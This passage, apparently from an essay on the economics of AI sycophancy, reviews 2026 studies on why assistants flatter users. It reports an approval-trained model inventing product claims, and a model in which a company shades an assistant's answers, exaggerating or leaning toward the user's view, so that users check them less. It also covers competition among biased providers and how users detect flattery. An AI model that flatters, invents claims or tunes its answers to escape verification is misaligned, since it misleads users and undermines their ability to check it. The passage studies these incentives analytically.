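An experiment with a simulated audience can show that rewarding approval is enough to make a model more deceptive, even if nobody asks it to deceive, but not that real customers would keep rewarding the deception. In a test with human judges, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But the judges never received the products, so they couldn't discover, for example, that a watch case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims.

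The simulation also doesn't separate competition from the profit motive. A monopolist that trained its model to sell more could get the same result.

### Checking only the surprising answers

A company may have a reason to flatter users even if users don't reward agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a user who already has a view on a subject but doesn't know how reliable the assistant is on it. The company wants the assistant to look as reliable as advertised, even on subjects where it is less reliable.

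The motive to look well informed, by itself, produces exaggeration instead of flattery. A well-informed adviser often has evidence that should change the user's mind, while a poorly informed one should stay closer to what the user already believed. A weak assistant can therefore look better informed by moving its answers away from the user's view.

Suppose a homeowner expects a repair to cost 10,000, and the assistant's honest estimate is 12,000. With the parameters from one of Cheng and Reshidi's illustrations, the best answer for the company is about 13,600 if the homeowner never checks answers and about 12,400 if she checks a quarter of them at random. If she checks every answer, it is about 12,100, still above the honest estimate.

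The result can reverse if she checks surprising answers more often. Checks tend to reveal that the assistant is weaker than advertised, so the company gains from answers that attract fewer of them. When the advertised reliability is almost perfect, the company chooses the answer that minimises

chance of a check × (v + d²)

where v is the variance of the assistant's own uncertainty and d is how far the answer departs from its honest estimate.

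Suppose costs are measured in thousands, v equals 1, and the homeowner checks 10 percent of answers that match her expectation, plus 10 percentage points more for every thousand of difference. The honest answer of 12,000 then has a 30 percent chance of being checked, for a loss of 0.30. An answer of 11,800 has a 28 percent chance, for a loss of 0.28 × 1.04, or about 0.29. Moving slightly towards her view therefore reduces the loss, but moving to 11,000 raises it to 0.20 × 2, or 0.40.

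If this model is right, removing users' approval from training wouldn't remove every incentive to flatter. Asking users to check more wouldn't be enough either, because checking all answers equally leads back to exaggeration. The model predicts that sycophancy will fade on subjects where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised. It assumes that the company chooses the assistant's answers strategically and knows how reliable the assistant is on each subject. There is no direct evidence yet that companies behave this way.

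### Competing for one user at a time

Competition plays a more helpful role in a second model, from *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). In this model, providers have their own interests in what users do. For example, a drug manufacturer might sponsor a medical assistant that favours its products. Users pick whichever assistant serves them best.

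Competition protects users in this model if the providers' biases can cancel out. Suppose two providers care about a patient's health, but one gains 3 when the patient takes a certain drug and the other, which sells a rival drug, loses 3. The average of their interests is then the patient's health. Any change that helps the patient raises this average, so at least one provider must gain from it, and that provider can win the patient by offering it.

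This protection works when providers can personalise their assistants. In every equilibrium, each user does about as well as they would with an assistant that fully shared their interests but knew only what all the providers know. The protection can fail if each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, because a provider might withhold information from all its users to stop some of them from doing something it dislikes. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which users learn almost nothing useful.

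Flattery fits these assumptions poorly because, if every provider gains when users keep coming back, their biases point the same way and can't cancel out. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) find that a second biased news source helps the audience if it leans the opposite way and stands to lose enough from misreporting. A second flattering assistant leans the same way as the first, so this finding doesn't apply to it.

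Collina and colleagues also assume that users choose and use assistants in the way that serves them best, but someone who picks the assistant that feels most understanding may not do so. Personalisation could make matters worse for such a user, because an assistant that remembers past conversations can learn which kinds of praise work. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent evidence that personalisation may increase sycophancy. Johnen's banks similarly earned more once they knew which customers were naive.

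### What users can see and learn

Buyers are better protected when they can judge quality, and people can recognise flattery when researchers ask them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. The advice itself is often harder to judge. A programmer can run the code an assistant writes, but the quality of advice about a quarrel is closer to a credence quality, because the user rarely finds out what an apology would have achieved.

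Some users learn to spot flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Users described detecting ChatGPT's flattery by asking rival assistants the same question, proposing deliberately bad ideas or pretending to be someone else. People who post about such tests are probably more alert to flattery than most users.

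The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary users learn to discount flattery. In the economic tasks, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less. They may have learned to discount flattery, but the two groups could also differ in other ways. But in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt more understood by the flattering assistant over time. With experience, users may learn to discount an assistant's arguments but still find its sympathy just as appealing.

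Nobody has measured what share of users are naive about flattery. Some of the 54.6 percent who chose the flattering assistant may have known what they wanted. Noshin and colleagues found that some users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation deliberately sought affirmation. To separate mistakes from urges, researchers could ask people in advance which assistant they would want after their next argument, then see which one they use. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that what people say they want from AI may differ from what they prefer when they use it.

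An honest assistant is in a better position than Gabaix and Laibson's honest hotel, because users who see through flattery get no discount for putting up with it. They can switch to a franker assistant or ask their current one to be blunt. Some users also seem to want frankness, since 45.4 percent of participants in the choice experiment preferred the neutral or challenging assistant.

Even so, all 102 models in the scan favoured the user. Companies may set one default to suit the majority and leave everyone else to ask for something different. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles would protect people who like flattery, because most of their participants chose the flattering style after trying the alternatives.
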